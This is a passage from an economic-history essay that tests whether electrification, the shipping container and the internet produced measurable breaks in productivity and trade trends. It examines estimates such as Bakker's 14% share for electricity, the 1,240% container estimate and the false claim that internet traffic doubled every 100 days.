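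The 1900 result is less secure than the 1920 result. The station map dates from 1912, so it may include stations that had not yet opened in 1900. With a list of 44 stations that did exist in 1900, the estimates are much noisier and the gains appear by 1920.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The estimates imply that 1% more electric horsepower per unit of output raises labour productivity by 1.5%, so doubling it would nearly triple productivity. Between 1900 and 1920, electric horsepower per worker in the average industry rose more than eightfold, but output per hour in manufacturing rose by 28%. Being near a station probably also helped industries that used a lot of power in other ways.

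*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, when the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. The reports allow a *staggered adoption comparison*, which compares firms that adopted a technology at different dates to separate its effect from common trends. Factories that switched to electricity increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Following the same mill over time addresses the concern that better-run mills electrified first, but a mill may still have electrified just when its prospects were improving.

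Extra capital and energy explained little of the rise in output per worker, and the factories did not add night shifts or move to better products. Reorganisation is the natural remaining explanation, but Damron's evidence for it is mostly indirect. Factories were more likely to electrify if they ran on steam rather than water, belonged to a corporation, or stood within 30 km of a hydropower plant. This suggests old equipment, finance and access to the grid kept others from electrifying.

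### How much of it did electricity cause?

Local studies measure gains relative to factories with less access to electricity, so they cannot give its share of the national acceleration. For that, economists use *growth accounting*. The basic formula is

ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − α·ΔK/K − (1 − α)·ΔL/L

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and ΔA/A is TFP growth. The same calculation works per hour of labour. In manufacturing in the 1920s, output per hour grew by 5.45% a year. A more skilled workforce contributed 0.43 points and more capital per hour 0.29, which leaves 4.73 points of TFP growth. TFP is a remainder, so it includes new technology, better management, recovery from war and errors in the other terms. Assigning part of it to electricity takes a further step.

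Bakker and colleagues took that step with a regression across 19 manufacturing industries. They asked whether TFP growth sped up more in the industries where electric horsepower per hour worked grew fastest, and found

acceleration = 2.41 + 0.19 × growth in electric horsepower per hour

with both in percentage points a year. An industry whose electric horsepower per hour grew by 5% a year therefore sped up by about one point more than an industry where it did not grow at all. But the second industry would still have sped up by 2.4 points, and the average acceleration was only about 3.4. In the 1930s the relationship disappears.

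Bakker and colleagues add the productivity growth of electrical machinery makers and electric utilities, and attribute to electricity 0.23 percentage points of the economy's 1.63% annual total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the 1920s, or about 14%. The share within manufacturing works out at about 15%. Earlier estimates were higher. Damron reports that estimates in the literature, including David's, range from a quarter to a half of manufacturing's TFP growth.

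The 14% could be too low or too high. Comparing industries detects only effects that differ between them, so if electricity helped all factories equally, that help would be counted in the 2.4 points instead. The 14% could be too high because fast-growing industries built new plants, which had modern motors whether or not the motors caused the growth.

Crocker's reports allow a rough check. If unit drive raised output per hour by 25% and all of American manufacturing converted during the 1920s, it would have added 2.2 points a year to growth, about half of the 4.2-point acceleration in output per hour. If only half of manufacturing converted, it would have added 1.2 points, a little over a quarter. Even a quarter may be too high, because some plants had converted before 1920 and the 25% comes from people who were enthusiastic about motors. On the other hand, the check leaves out later inventions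 that unit drive made possible. Electricity was probably a real cause of the boom, but not the main one.

The pattern across industries also points to other causes. TFP grew fastest in petroleum products, transport equipment, rubber and chemicals, at around 7 to 8% a year, and the first three owed much to the car. All 19 industries grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous two decades. We would expect such broad gains from a technology that every factory can use, but also from a general recovery from the war. Bakker and colleagues mostly credit American schooling, research and competition, which let productive firms replace weaker ones.

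*Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, 2004) uses historical patent citations to examine a narrower question, whether electricity was the kind of technology that leads to inventions in many fields. Citations can show which later inventions built on electrical ones, but they cannot date or measure a rise in factory productivity, so they don't settle the dispute over the 1920s.

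### Could anyone have refuted the long lag before the boom?

The long-lag argument is easy to misuse because it explains why an expected effect is missing. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, stresses the need for "an appropriately long time-frame". Unless someone specifies how long, no number of disappointing years can count against the argument. *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, a recent commentary that applies the idea to AI, adds that a new technology may even seem to hurt productivity growth at first, because firms invest before they see the extra output. If so, the argument is consistent with falling, flat or rising productivity. In 1919, after American factories had been using electric motors for 36 years, the national productivity figures looked the same as they would have if the motors were never going to raise productivity.

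But other evidence could have refuted the argument. If productivity is flat because few factories have reorganised, the few that have should already be more productive. A comparison that found no advantage for factories with a motor on each machine would have shown the argument was wrong, whatever the national figures were. Crocker's reports were a weak version of this test, since they had no comparison group and probably came from satisfied customers. In 1912 North Carolina began asking factories for the value of their output, so a statistician could have started comparing electrified mills with the rest well before the boom.

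Printing adopted electricity early. Printers and publishers had over a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889, and Fiszbein and colleagues note that the industry already ran mostly on electricity by 1900. Its TFP grew by 3.7% a year from 1899 to 1909, the fastest of the 19 manufacturing industries in the estimates of Bakker and colleagues, and by 3.4% a year in the 1920s, when growth surged in the others. One industry is thin evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if gains came soon after adoption, rather than decades later, and the national delay came from slow adoption.

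The distinction matters because a forecaster can measure slow adoption while it is happening. Suppose a tenth of manufacturing had converted to unit drive between 1900 and 1910 and gained 25%. Manufacturing productivity would have risen by an extra 2.5% over the decade, or a quarter of a point a year, which is too little to see in the data. The flat figures of 1910 were therefore weak evidence against electricity and no evidence for it. Anyone who argues that slow adoption is hiding the gains from a newer technology should say what share of firms have reorganised around it, how much those firms have gained, and when the total should be large enough to see.

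## Did the shipping container transform world trade?

Shipping containers spread much faster than electric motors had. In Britain they carried about 20% of the trade that could fit into them in 1967 and about 80% by 1973, according to *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015). Adjusted for inflation, world trade rose from $0.45 trillion in the early 1960s to $3.4 trillion in 1990, and its growth picked up in the early 1970s.

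Popular histories treat the container as a cause of the boom. Marc Levinson writes in *The Box That Shrank the World* that by making shipping cheaper, it "made possible a vast expansion of international trade". In *The Box* (2006), a well-known history of the container, he was more guarded and called its importance to the world economy "impossible to quantify". Economists have tried, and their estimates of the extra trade range from 14% to 1,240%.

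### What changed on the docks

Before the container, dockworkers loaded manufactured goods piece by piece, in sacks, barrels and crates. The trade calls this *break-bulk* shipping. A shipment could be handled a dozen times between factory and customer, and ships often spent two-thirds of their working time in port.

On 26 April 1956 a crane at Newark lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto the Ideal-X, an old tanker that the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean had converted. Five days later, as Levinson (2017) recounts, the ship reached Houston, where trucks collected the boxes and drove them to local factories and warehouses. The cargo stayed in the boxes at both ports. The first purpose-built crane, introduced in 1959, could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than forty times what a gang of dockworkers averaged.

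The most famous figures compare the cost of loading a ton of cargo: $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary freighter in 1956 and 15.8 cents on McLean's ship, a fall of 97%. Hicks's *Innovations in transportation* reproduces them from a passage that credits Levinson's book. Both figures are rough. INFORMS (2008), a professional society for operations researchers, calls the $5.83 an estimate, and McLean's own experts, who had a new service to promote, calculated the 15.8 cents.

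These figures also cover loading alone. Before containers, port costs made up 48.7% of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, according to a breakdown by port authorities. The ocean voyage made up 24.4%, and land transport the rest. If containers had cut port costs by 97% and changed nothing else, the door-to-door cost would have fallen by 47%.

For its first ten years, the container was used mainly in American shipping, and lines used boxes of different sizes that were incompatible with each other's equipment. The International Organization for Standardization settled the sizes in 1964 and the rules for strength and lifting in 1965, and the first transatlantic services began in 1966. If the container transformed world trade, the break should therefore come after 1966, not after the more famous date of 1956.

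The table's figures for dock labour and journey time come from a 1972 review by the consultancy McKinsey, which Bernhofen and colleagues summarise. The row on ocean freight comes from Hummels (2007), *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*.

| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading cost per ton | $5.83 | $0.158 (1956) | down 97% |
| Cargo per hour of dock labour, UK and Europe | 1.7 tons (1965) | 30 tons (1970–71) | up 18-fold |
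| Share of a ship's working time in port | often two-thirds | no comparable figure | large fall |
| Journey, Europe to Australia | 70 days | 34 days | down 51% |
| Ocean freight as a share of the goods' value | 1950s level | not much lower by the 2000s | small |
| Door-to-door cost | no reliable series | no reliable series | unknown |
| World trade after inflation | $0.45 trillion (early 1960s) | $3.4 trillion (1990) | up 7.6-fold |

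### Why ocean freight rates did not fall

Freight rates hardly fell, although they should have if containers made shipping so much cheaper. Hummels argues that other costs, mainly fuel, rose and largely cancelled the gains from technology. Suppose a shipment costs $100 to send by sea: $50 for handling, $10 for fuel and $40 for everything else. If containers cut handling to $20 but the price of fuel then quadruples, the shipment still costs $100. A chart of freight rates would be flat, even though the same shipment would now cost $130 without containers.

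Ocean shipping rates rose between 1974 and 1984, and Hummels found that higher oil prices had eroded the savings from containers. After accounting for other costs, he found that doubling the share of trade shipped in containers lowered shipping costs by 3 to 13%.

Averaging freight costs over only the goods that are shipped can also hide a fall. Suppose one product costs 5% of its value to ship, and another would cost 20%, so nobody ships it. Containers halve both rates, and traders start to ship equal values of each. The average freight cost rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though the rate for each product has halved.

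A freight rate also leaves out much of what the customer gains. A price index counts a ton delivered in 34 days the same as a ton delivered in 70, though the faster service is better. Hummels suspected that the real gains from containers lay in such improvements, and nobody has a good measure of them. At 15% interest a year, 36 fewer days at sea saves 1.5% of the value of the goods. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) cites a later estimate by Hummels and Georg Schaur that each day in transit costs between 0.6% and 2.1% of a good's value. At those rates, saving 36 days would be worth between 22% and 76% of their value. The higher numbers are hard to believe for goods that people were willing to send to Australia by sea.

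Estimates of theft have the same problem. Brooks and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 25% of cargo was lost to pilferage before containers. Yet in 1965, insurance between Europe and Australia cost £0.24 a ton on cargo worth about £60 a ton. That is 0.4% of the cargo's value, so insurers cannot have expected to lose a quarter of it.

In *Market Entry and Trade Weighted Import Costs*, Bridgman finds very little decline in American freight costs between 1974 and 2006, and argues that trade costs fell too slowly to explain the growth of trade. But containers had already taken over the busiest routes by 1974, so the series has no pre-container baseline.

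A comparison within a single year avoids the fuel problem, because the oil price is the same for all shipments. *Shipping inside the Box* (Coşar and Demir, 2018) compares freight and insurance charges on American imports in 2013, matching containers with break-bulk cargo of the same product from the same country. The median charge per kilogram was 20% lower for containers. Some of this difference may reflect which shipments firms chose to put in containers, but it is much larger than the long freight series would suggest.

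### Comparing countries that adopted at different dates

The growth of world trade cannot by itself show whether the container transformed it, because too much else changed. Governments phased in large tariff cuts between 1968 and 1972. The jump in oil prices in 1973–74 may also have inflated the trade figures, since more expensive oil counts as more trade if the figures are adjusted for inflation with a general price index.

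A staggered adoption comparison is meant to remove such common influences. The simplest version compares two countries at two dates, where country A opens a container port between the dates and country B does not.

| | Trade before | Trade after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (adopts) | 100 | 180 | 80% |
| Country B (does not) | 80 | 120 | 50% |

Trade grew by 80% in A, from 100 to 180, and by 50% in B, which had no containers. If A had grown at B's rate, its trade would have reached 150. The actual 180 is 20% higher, so we would credit containers with a 20% increase, not the full 80%. Economists use logarithms for this calculation because they turn growth rates into differences: (ln 180 − ln 100) − (ln 120 − ln 80) = 0.182, and e^0.182 − 1 = 20%.

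When countries adopt containers at different times, those that have not yet adopted them serve as the comparison for those that have. Later, early adopters also serve as the comparison for late ones. If containers are still making the early adopters' trade grow faster at that point, the estimated effect on late adopters will be too low.

The bigger weakness is that A's trade might have grown even without containers. Suppose A had just won a contract to export car parts and built the port to ship them. Its trade would have reached 175 with old-fashioned ships. Containers then raised trade by only 3%, but the comparison still gives 20%. Analysts usually check whether adopters were already growing faster before they adopted. This detects a difference in growth that began before the port, but not a boom that begins in the same year.

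### The estimate of 1,240%

Bernhofen and colleagues ran this comparison on trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They dated each country's adoption from when it first handled containers at a seaport or an inland rail terminal, as recorded in the industry publication *Containerisation International*. Counting rail matters for landlocked countries such as Austria, which adopted containers in 1968 through its rail links to foreign ports. By this measure, 122 countries adopted between 1966 and 1983, and 35 had not by 1990. Containers are little use if the destination port can't unload them, so the team counted a pair of countries as containerised only when both had adopted.

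Leaving out delayed effects, their equation is

Δln(x) = β₁·Δcont + β₂·(Δcont × prod) + β₃·Δpolicy + fixed effects + error

where x is the trade between two countries in one product group and Δ is the change over about five years. The variable cont is 1 when both countries have containers, and prod is 1 for products that German engineers judged suitable for containers in 1968. The policy variables record free trade agreements and joint membership of the GATT, the tariff treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. The fixed effects remove anything that raised all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, in a given period.

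The next table gives the cumulative effects over 15 years, adding up the statistically significant estimates.

| | Trade among 22 rich countries | Trade among all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries adopt containers | +1,240% | +900% |
| Both join the GATT | +194% | +55% |
| Free trade agreement | +68% | +61% |
| Extra gain for products that fit in containers | +17% | +14% |

The first row is the one people quote. Citing this study, Brooks and colleagues write that containerization "caused international trade to grow by more than 1,000 percent". Bernhofen and colleagues rightly warned against treating their own estimate as causal.

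The estimate is too large to apply to world trade as a whole. If containers had multiplied total trade by ten, trade without them would have been $0.34 trillion in 1990, a quarter less than in the early 1960s. The estimate is an average over hundreds of thousands of separate flows, half of them worth less than $78,000, and a tenfold increase in a tiny flow counts as much as a tenfold increase in a huge one. It is also relative to pairs of countries without containers, so trade that moved from one partner to another counts as a gain.

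The check on earlier growth also gives mixed results. In the full sample, trade between pairs of countries about to adopt containers had already grown 35% relative to other pairs over the previous five years, so part of the estimated 900% increase must have another cause. Pairs of rich countries pass the check in the main specification but fail it in two of the four variants, where their trade grew more slowly than that of other pairs before adoption. The estimate for rich countries is not very reliable, because it rises from 13-fold to almost 23-fold when each pair is allowed its own growth trend.

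The result is unstable, probably because adoption dates vary very little across the rich-country sample, despite its 227,501 observations. Of the 231 pairs, only the six formed by West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had containers at both ends by 1967. By the next observation, in 1972, every pair had them except the 21 that include Iceland. The result therefore depends heavily on those six pairs, which had barely a year of container service by 1967, and on Iceland.

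The comparison between products is more convincing. A boom between two countries should raise their trade in all goods, whereas containers should mainly raise trade in goods that fit inside them. Among rich countries, trade in those goods grew 17% relative to other goods in the first five years, with no significant further gain afterwards. In the terms used earlier, this is a jump rather than a slope change. Trade in those goods also showed no sign of having grown faster beforehand. A variant that reclassified products by how Americans shipped them in 2003 gives a gain of 85% over ten years, but in that version trade in the suitable products does seem to have already been growing faster.

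The 17% figure may well be too low because it leaves out shared gains, such as those from faster ports and better railways. The comparison between industries may understate the effect of electricity for the same reason.

### Deep harbours and Turkish exporters

Brooks and colleagues used geography to deal with the problem of self-selected adopters. Container ships sit deeper in the water than the ships they replaced, so harbours that were already deep were cheaper to convert. Before containers, a depth of more than 30 feet brought little advantage because few ships needed it. The team used the depth of ports in 1953 to predict which American counties would end up near a container port, then estimated growth using only that prediction. This leaves out ports that were built because local trade was booming.

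Between 1950 and 2010, the population of counties within 100 km of a container port grew by about 70% relative to counties more than 300 km away. The effect shrank with distance, to about 34% at 100–200 km and 22% at 200–300 km. Two checks support the method. Counties near deep harbours had not grown unusually fast between 1910 and 1950, and around the Great Lakes, where shallow ports adopted containers anyway, harbour depth was unrelated to later growth.

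This is good evidence that container ports changed where Americans live. It is much weaker evidence about trade, because the study does not measure trade after 1956 and people who moved to one county may have left another.

Coşar and Demir looked at trade directly, using every sizeable Turkish export by sea in 2013, from 27,241 firms to 139 countries. Containers had not taken over completely: they carried 54% of the exports by value. Because firms still chose between the two methods, their choices and sales reveal the relative costs. In the resulting model

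cost by container ÷ cost by break-bulk = 1.27 × distance^(−0.05)

with distance in kilometres. A container costs 27% more to get moving, but its cost rises more slowly with distance, and it becomes the cheaper option after about 100 km. At 10,400 km, the median distance between countries, the ratio is 0.80. Other versions of the model put the saving between 16% and 22%. Exporters also pay a higher fixed cost to use containers, which is why smaller firms often don't.

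The model implies that without containers, Turkish and American exports in a typical sector to an average destination would be about a third lower. Total exports by sea would fall less, by 14% for Turkey and 21% for the United States, because both countries sell more to nearby markets, where containers save less.

These figures depend on the model, which holds prices and rival suppliers in each market fixed and assumes that factories stay where they are. It also compares containers with break-bulk shipping as it was in 2013, with modern ports and machinery, so it probably understates the gain over the ships of 1956. Still, its result is much closer to Bernhofen and colleagues' 17% than to their 1,240%.

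### Which metrics show a break

Dock productivity shows an obvious break. Cargo handled per hour of labour rose 18-fold in about six years, after generations in which the methods had barely changed, and no plausible null model would produce that. Journey times on the Australian route also show a clear break. But we have only two readings for each measure, so we can't tell whether progress then returned to its old pace.

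Containers reduced costs, but ocean freight rates show no break, and in 1985 those rates would have made containers look like a disappointment. World trade sped up, but the total doesn't show how much of that was due to containers rather than tariff cuts and oil prices. The best evidence points to a one-time jump of about a fifth in the trade that containers could carry, with a wide margin of error, rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate of trade.

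An 18-fold gain on the docks could have a much smaller effect on world trade because port costs were only about half of the door-to-door cost. Firms also had to pay for containers, cranes and new ships, which left a saving of about 20% on a long voyage. Trade responds to cost, but many of the goods were going to nearby countries rather than on long voyages.

Forecasters in the 1960s made a different mistake, according to Levinson's book: they repeatedly assumed that trade would follow its existing trend while cargo gradually moved into containers. The economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories and not affect its clothing industry, because transport costs mattered so little to clothing makers. But Macy's in New York now finds it cheaper to buy a dress from Malaysia than from the city's garment district.

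## Did the internet change the trends it was said to change?

Many forecasters in the 1960s underestimated the shipping container. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies made the opposite mistake with the internet. They based their plans on the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been roughly true for two years but was false by the time the figure became famous. Another claim from those years, that computers and the internet had raised American productivity growth, has held up better, but the faster growth lasted only about nine years.

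### The source of the 100-day figure

The U.S. Department of Commerce's report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998) brought the figure to the public. Its introduction states as fact that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." Six pages later, the report gives the figure as an estimate by UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet *backbones*, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks. The endnotes for both passages cite a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which had taken the figure from UUNET. The Associated Press then attributed the doubling to "the government", although there had been no new measurement since UUNET's estimate.

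Even critics of the figure lost track of its source. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post about the damage the figure did, traces it to a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power, but that interview is cited in a different endnote, about car sales.

UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, was also the only source for the figure in reports by the Federal Communications Commission, according to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Executives kept repeating the figure for years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes the head of the network company Level 3, who told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

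### A two-year burst

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone and measured its traffic. Private companies then took over, and most published no traffic data. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) assembles estimates from the available evidence. The table gives its figures for each December and the growth they imply.

| December | Terabytes per month | Growth |
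|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0-fold |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7- to 2.7-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2-fold |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold |

Traffic grew 92-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling every 112 days, so UUNET's figure was close to correct for those two years. Dreazen attributes this growth to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned the internet from a tool for academics into a consumer service. Traffic then went back to doubling about once a year. Slides from the University of Minnesota extend the estimates to 2003, when traffic reached 140,000 to 250,000 terabytes a month, having grown 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year since 1996.

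Internet traffic jumped to a higher level without a lasting change in its growth rate. At the end of 1996 it was 23 times as high as it would have been if it had doubled every year since 1994, and then it grew at its old rate again.

The data source also changed during the burst, from measurements of one backbone to estimates for all of them. Coffman and Odlyzko believe the other backbones carried little traffic in 1994. Even if they had carried as much as the one the government measured, traffic would still have risen 46-fold in two years, so the change of source cannot explain the jump.

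### What 100-day doubling implies

A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. Over four years it grows about 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubles annually. People who used the figure often rounded it to "three months", which gives 16-fold growth a year, or "three or four months", which gives between 8-fold and 16-fold.

If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. The true figure was at least a thousand times smaller. Coffman and Odlyzko put the number of American users at about 150 million, so each user would have had to average about 750 kilobits per second, day and night. A typical home modem could carry at most 28 kilobits per second, and Odlyzko notes that people typically used their modems for less than an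 hour a day.

One more year of data was enough to test the claim. For the end of 1997, the claim implied about 19,000 terabytes a month, while annual doubling implied 3,000. The estimate of 2,500 to 4,000 is rough, but it is far below 19,000.

A defender of the figure could have pointed out that full networks were holding back some traffic in 1997. In August 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network operators about the period, and several veterans recalled that manufacturers and local telephone companies could not supply equipment and lines fast enough. But capacity grew rapidly in 1997 and 1998, and traffic still only doubled each year.

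The British academic network JANET provides a direct test. In May 1998 it doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and in a press release it reported brisk use of the new line, with afternoon peaks close to the new limit. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily totals and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. Traffic rose by 18% from the Wednesday to Friday of the week before the upgrade to the same days two weeks later.

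### Capacity counted as traffic

Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to the same mailing list, explained that between 1997 and 2001 UUNET's executives were usually talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, but the press and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither of them seems to have noticed the difference.

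Traffic and capacity can grow at very different rates. On the link between the Swiss academic network SWITCH and the United States, Odlyzko found that traffic grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold. Using capacity to measure demand on that link would have overstated the growth in demand by a factor of about five.

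The unit UUNET used to measure capacity made the gap wider. In a talk in May 2000, its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, measured capacity in "OC12-miles", the number of lines of a standard speed multiplied by their length. By that measure the network doubled every four months. But extending a line from 500 miles to 1,000 doubles its OC12-miles even if it carries no extra data. According to Odlyzko, O'Dell wrote at the end of that year that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

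One participant in the 2010 discussion remembered the claim as describing UUNET's traffic, which would make it a reasonable statement about a single fast-growing company. Even that claim could have been true only briefly. If UUNET's traffic had grown 12.6-fold a year while total traffic doubled, its share would have risen more than sixfold every year. Coffman and Odlyzko report that people often credited UUNET with over 30% of backbone traffic in 2000. At that growth rate, its share would have been under 1% two years earlier, but UUNET was already one of the largest backbones in 1997.

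WorldCom later denied any intent to mislead. Its executive Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, told Dreazen that the figure honestly described the demand UUNET was seeing from its customers. Although some versions of the claim were about capacity, UUNET's chief operating officer told The Washington Post in September 2000 that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

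### Why the correction did not spread

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) published an early correction, *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, six months after the Commerce Department's report. They put growth at about 100% a year.

Many engineers at large networks already knew the figure was wrong. The veterans who wrote to Odlyzko in 2010 had been sure of it by the late 1990s, because they had seen the traffic their companies exchanged with UUNET and had talked to its suppliers. They kept quiet partly out of loyalty to a small profession and partly because the figure helped them win budgets. Managers at one network company feared that if they admitted to slower growth, people would think they were losing market share.

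People at small companies were more likely to believe it, because their own traffic sometimes did grow very fast. One recalled 1,000-fold growth in two years. A new company's growth is weak evidence of how fast the whole internet is growing, since the company may be taking customers from others or starting from almost nothing.

At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service were still telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko, who had worked in AT&T's research laboratory, showed the managers that it was doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share instead of losing it, but he recalls that many of those present seemed disappointed.

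### What the figure cost

Companies spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world, according to *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, June 2001). Estimates of the waste vary widely. *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*, a company press release on Mondaq, cites a consultant who compared capital spending from 1997 to 2002 with what actual demand justified and found an excess of at least $70 billion. TaoSecurity quotes an Economist estimate of $150 billion spent on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere. It also quotes a figure of around $1 trillion for total losses in telecommunications, which probably includes investors' losses on shares.

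The share of fibre in use is a poor measure of the waste. The Deseret News article gave the share as 5% and Dreazen's gave it as 2.7%. But digging accounts for most of the cost of a cable, so companies routinely lay spare strands. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each strand. According to The Economist's figures, the amount of fibre rose fivefold in the four years from the start of 1998 and the capacity of each strand rose 100-fold, so total potential capacity rose 500-fold.

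Internet traffic rose about 16-fold over those years, but by the same account demand for capacity rose only fourfold. The fourfold figure probably includes telephone calls and private business lines. Voice calls still made up over half of American long-distance traffic at the end of 2000, so when internet traffic doubled, the total rose by only about 30%. Measuring demand by internet traffic alone therefore also made it look stronger than it was.

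If traffic had really doubled every 100 days, even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. The companies' plans made some sense if the figure was right, but the better electronics alone would have handled the actual growth. The false figure probably caused a good part of the overbuilding, though a company with an accurate forecast could also fail. Global Crossing planned its first Atlantic cable on the assumption that demand would double every year. Rivals who expected much faster growth laid their own cables, prices collapsed, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

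The Commerce Department's report also compares how quickly technologies were adopted, but the result depends on the start dates chosen. By its count, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13, the personal computer 16 and the internet only four. The internet's four years begin in 1993, when the first popular graphical browser appeared, while the personal computer's 16 begin with the first kit, which only hobbyists would have bought. Counting from 1991, when the government lifted its restrictions on commercial use, the internet took six years. Counting from 1969, when its predecessor, the Arpanet, started, it took 28. The radio and television figures also count only Americans, while the internet figure counts users worldwide.

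### Did American productivity growth break?

The second claim was more cautious at first. In February 1998 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that output per hour had been growing faster and that advances in computing and communications "appear to have been a major force". The Commerce Department quoted him but added that government data contained little direct evidence of gains outside the industries that made the technology. It said the statistics might be missing the gains, or firms might not have reorganised yet, which was David's argument about electricity.

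Hansen's 2001 paper was one of the first to apply tests for a break at an unknown date to this question. Hansen studied output per hour in durable-goods manufacturing, which covers long-lasting products such as cars, machinery and computers. A simple model of this kind is

Δy(t) = α + ρΔy(t − 1) + u(t)

where Δy is productivity growth, ρ measures how much of one period's growth carries over into the next, and u is a random shock. Average growth in the long run is α/(1 − ρ). If α rises from 1 to 1.5 while ρ stays at 0.5, long-run growth rises from 2% to 3%. Hansen tested for changes both in these parameters and in the size of the shocks, and estimated confidence intervals for the break dates. But durable manufacturing includes the computer makers themselves, so a break in this series could come from better ways of making computers, even if nobody gained anything from using them.

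Fernald (2007), in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements*, tested for trend breaks in the whole private business sector, using quarterly data from 1950 to mid-2004. He used the Bai-Perron method and found two breaks, a slowdown after the start of 1973 and a speed-up after the start of 1997. The tests rejected the hypothesis of no breaks at the 5% level, both against an unknown number of breaks and against exactly two.

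A test of no breaks against a single break did not detect a break, because productivity had grown at similar rates before 1973 and after 1997. An analyst who ran only the simplest test would have concluded that productivity growth had been stable for half a century.

The usual 15% trimming would also have excluded the true break date. In a sample of 217 quarters, it rules out any break in the last eight years, so a search in mid-2004 could not have found a break after mid-1996. Finding a break in 1997 required trimming less of the sample.

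Other tests gave weaker results. *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth* (Jimeno, Moral and Saiz, 2006) applied three tests for instability to GDP per hour. Only one rejected a stable process for the United States, and the Quandt test did not. Bai-Perron tests on the same data did indicate at least one break. When Jimeno and colleagues estimated two breaks, the dates were around 1973 and in 1996–97.

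Part of the disagreement may come from a shift in the variance of American productivity growth around 1983. Jimeno and colleagues, who found this shift, warn that it weakens the tests and can make their results wrong. The evidence for a break in the mid-1990s is therefore good, but less decisive than Fernald's results alone suggest. None of these tests dates the break to exactly 1995, the year most accounts use.

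### Using computers or making them

In 2000, Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to estimate that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s.

They measure technology's contribution to productivity growth in two parts. The first is the productivity growth of computer makers, weighted by the size of those firms. The second comes from firms that use computers, and equals the growth in equipment per hour of work multiplied by that equipment's share of national income. For example, if computers, software and communications equipment earn 6% of national income and the stock per hour of work grows by 15% a year, their use adds 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

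This calculation assumes that equipment produces enough to cover its cost. If a firm buys computers that turn out to be useless, growth accounting still counts them as contributing to growth, because it is based on what firms own rather than what the equipment achieves. The assumption is harder to defend for the late 1990s, when some of the new communications equipment went into networks that hardly anyone used.

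Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. He argued in 2000 that part of the speed-up was cyclical, because firms in a boom get more out of their existing workers before hiring new ones. After removing this effect, he found that the improvement in underlying productivity was confined to durable manufacturing, about 12% of the economy, and above all to computer making. This implied that the internet had done almost nothing for productivity in the rest of the economy.

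According to the cyclical part of the argument, the boom was raising productivity growth, so a recession should have lowered it. A recession came in 2001, but Fernald describes productivity growth in the early 2000s as exceptional, even as hours worked fell. This counts heavily against the cycle as the main explanation, although firms that cut jobs quickly may have temporarily raised output per hour.

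In a 2002 paper, Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared 61 industries and found that productivity growth sped up more in those that used information technology most intensively. Nearly all of the national acceleration came from industries that either made the technology or used it heavily. The comparison resembles the one Bakker and colleagues made between industries with more and less electric horsepower, and it has a similar weakness, since industries may have bought more computers because they expected to grow. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a gain confined to computer factories.

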